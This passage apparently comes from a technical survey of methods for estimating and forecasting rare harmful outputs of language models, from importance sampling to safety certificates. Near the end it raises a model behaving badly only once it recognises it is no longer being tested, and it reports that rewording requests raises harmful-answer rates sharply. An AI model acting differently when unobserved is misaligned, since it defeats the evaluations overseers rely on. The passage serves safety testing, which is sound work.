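One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $G$ in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\Big[\frac{D(x)}{G(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{event}]\Big].$$

If an input is 1,000 times as likely under $G$ as under the original distribution $D$, it gets a weight of 1/1,000. Wu and Hilton tried one version of this method that chooses each token separately and another that takes combinations of tokens into account.

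The other family of methods, activation extrapolation, records the network's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the values that produce the target token. It doesn't need to find any input that causes the event. The better of two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but they are realistic only if the two parts are independent.

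The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
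| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better at every size, but its estimates were still rough. An estimate has a loss of 1.48 if it is about four times too low or about eleven times too high.

The scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone who needs the estimate wouldn't have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that needs no such adjustment because it stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also added a version of multilevel splitting that works on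 the network's internal numbers. It beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombining parts did better than splitting because it mostly erred by overestimating.

The reference probabilities are uncertain too. When the probability is one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four events, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence and not a safety certificate, and nobody has tested their method on models with more than four layers.

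Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can trace back to its input, then finding an input that gives a particular code is hopeless. Importance sampling would fail because it has to find such an input. But the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

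Other researchers hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration with the formula above. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than when sampling from the original model, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

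In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, using a copy of the model trained to produce the event. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 draws from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. In their comparison, the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

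The 800-fold gain was for a simple event, the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in the answer. Both the event's true probability and a score that guides training towards it are easy to compute. A score for "the agent deleted important data" would be much harder to write. If the score overlooks one way for the event to happen, the altered copy may rarely produce the event that way. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the sampled data.

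Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of an altered copy. Their method pauses at intervals to copy unfinished answers from rare groups and drop some from common ones. It weights each copy so that the estimate is correct on average, however the answers are grouped. In a test on a small story-writing model, the probability of a toxic story was 0.0000124. The best version of the method averaged 0.0000129 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation was 0.00002, so a single run is unreliable. With that much variation, the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

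Drawing from the original model helps when the definition of harm changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling and reused the old answers. Two methods that steer towards the original event then gave estimates that were about 60% off, while the estimates from Liu and colleagues' method were 1% to 14% off.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

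Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask what a test on hundreds of queries implies about many thousands. Their basic quantity is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest values, and a larger deployment will usually contain worse queries than the test did. The method extends the trend:

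1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, which gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples. For many distributions, the largest values approach a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives such a line. Along this line, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in 100 million and the worst of 1,000 has one in a million. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 18.4 to 13.8, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor repeatedly gives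 a forecast for the worst query of about one in 32,000 for 10,000 queries, one in 2,400 for 100,000 and one in 340 for a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. For the worst query, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% were wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. A method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for those of Jones and colleagues.

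The product formula for unequal risks combined the measured and extrapolated probabilities into a forecast of the chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The chance of at least one bad answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, although these probabilities were large enough to measure by repeated sampling. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, where the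 queries were ordinary instructions for assistants, written without harmful intent. A deployment with billions of queries would require a much longer extrapolation than any of these tests.

### Certificates for language models

*Lumos* (2025) describes the usual statistical certificate, a confidence interval for the share of acceptable answers to prompts drawn from a stated distribution.

For a single prompt, the same interval starts at zero whenever the sample contains no harmful answer, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They get a better lower limit by treating all possible answers as a branching tree and counting every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful. The probabilities of separate harmful branches can't add up to more than the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search is incomplete.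 If a search finds two branches with probabilities of 1 and 3 in 10 million, the true figure is at least 4 in 10 million. This limit is certain if the judge is right, but it can only prove that a model is unsafe. Showing that harm is rare requires an upper limit, which still comes from sampling.

*BEAVER* (2025) combines guaranteed bounds for each prompt with a random sample of prompts. In a privacy test with adversarial instructions, it showed with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of the contexts were risky.

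Worst-case certificates for text also exist, but they take far more computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a form of randomized smoothing to certify that a filter still detects a harmful prompt after limited changes to the prompt. Each certificate takes a million samples, and the experiments, with 50 prompts per setting, took about two weeks in total on eight graphics cards. Each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. If those errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong certificate among 50 could be as high as 39%.

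### Users who search for failures

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This distribution can include queries from hostile users, as it did for their chemical and biological queries, but only if those users don't adapt to the model's answers. Users who adapt shift towards queries that work and can share them with others, so the failure rate changes and the tries are no longer independent.

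Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguard. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The lower estimate may be too low, since importance sampling can miss some kinds of answer, but the difference is too large to ignore.

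Angell and colleagues also used part of this collection to forecast how bad the worst query in the rest would be, with good results. The unseen part was only a little over twice as large as the part they measured, and both came from the same rewording process. The result therefore supports forecasts for a larger number of similar users, but not for users who deliberately search for queries that make the model fail.

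Wu and Hilton suggest a way to cover unexpected inputs, including those to which a model responds badly only because it recognizes that it is no longer being tested. An assessor could choose a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under it. If that probability is lower than that of the least likely input, no input can cause the catastrophe. But if inputs are 20 tokens drawn uniformly from the 48,262 that their models use, each input has a probability of about one in $10^{94}$. Their estimators were tested on probabilities down to one in $10^9$, and even an estimate that small would be consistent with a vast number of inputs on which the model fails every time.

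Jones and colleagues note that searching directly for failures during testing can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and, like any attack, can miss real ones. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as users change. This would reveal a gradual shift, but a user who finds a failing query can exploit it before the forecast is updated.
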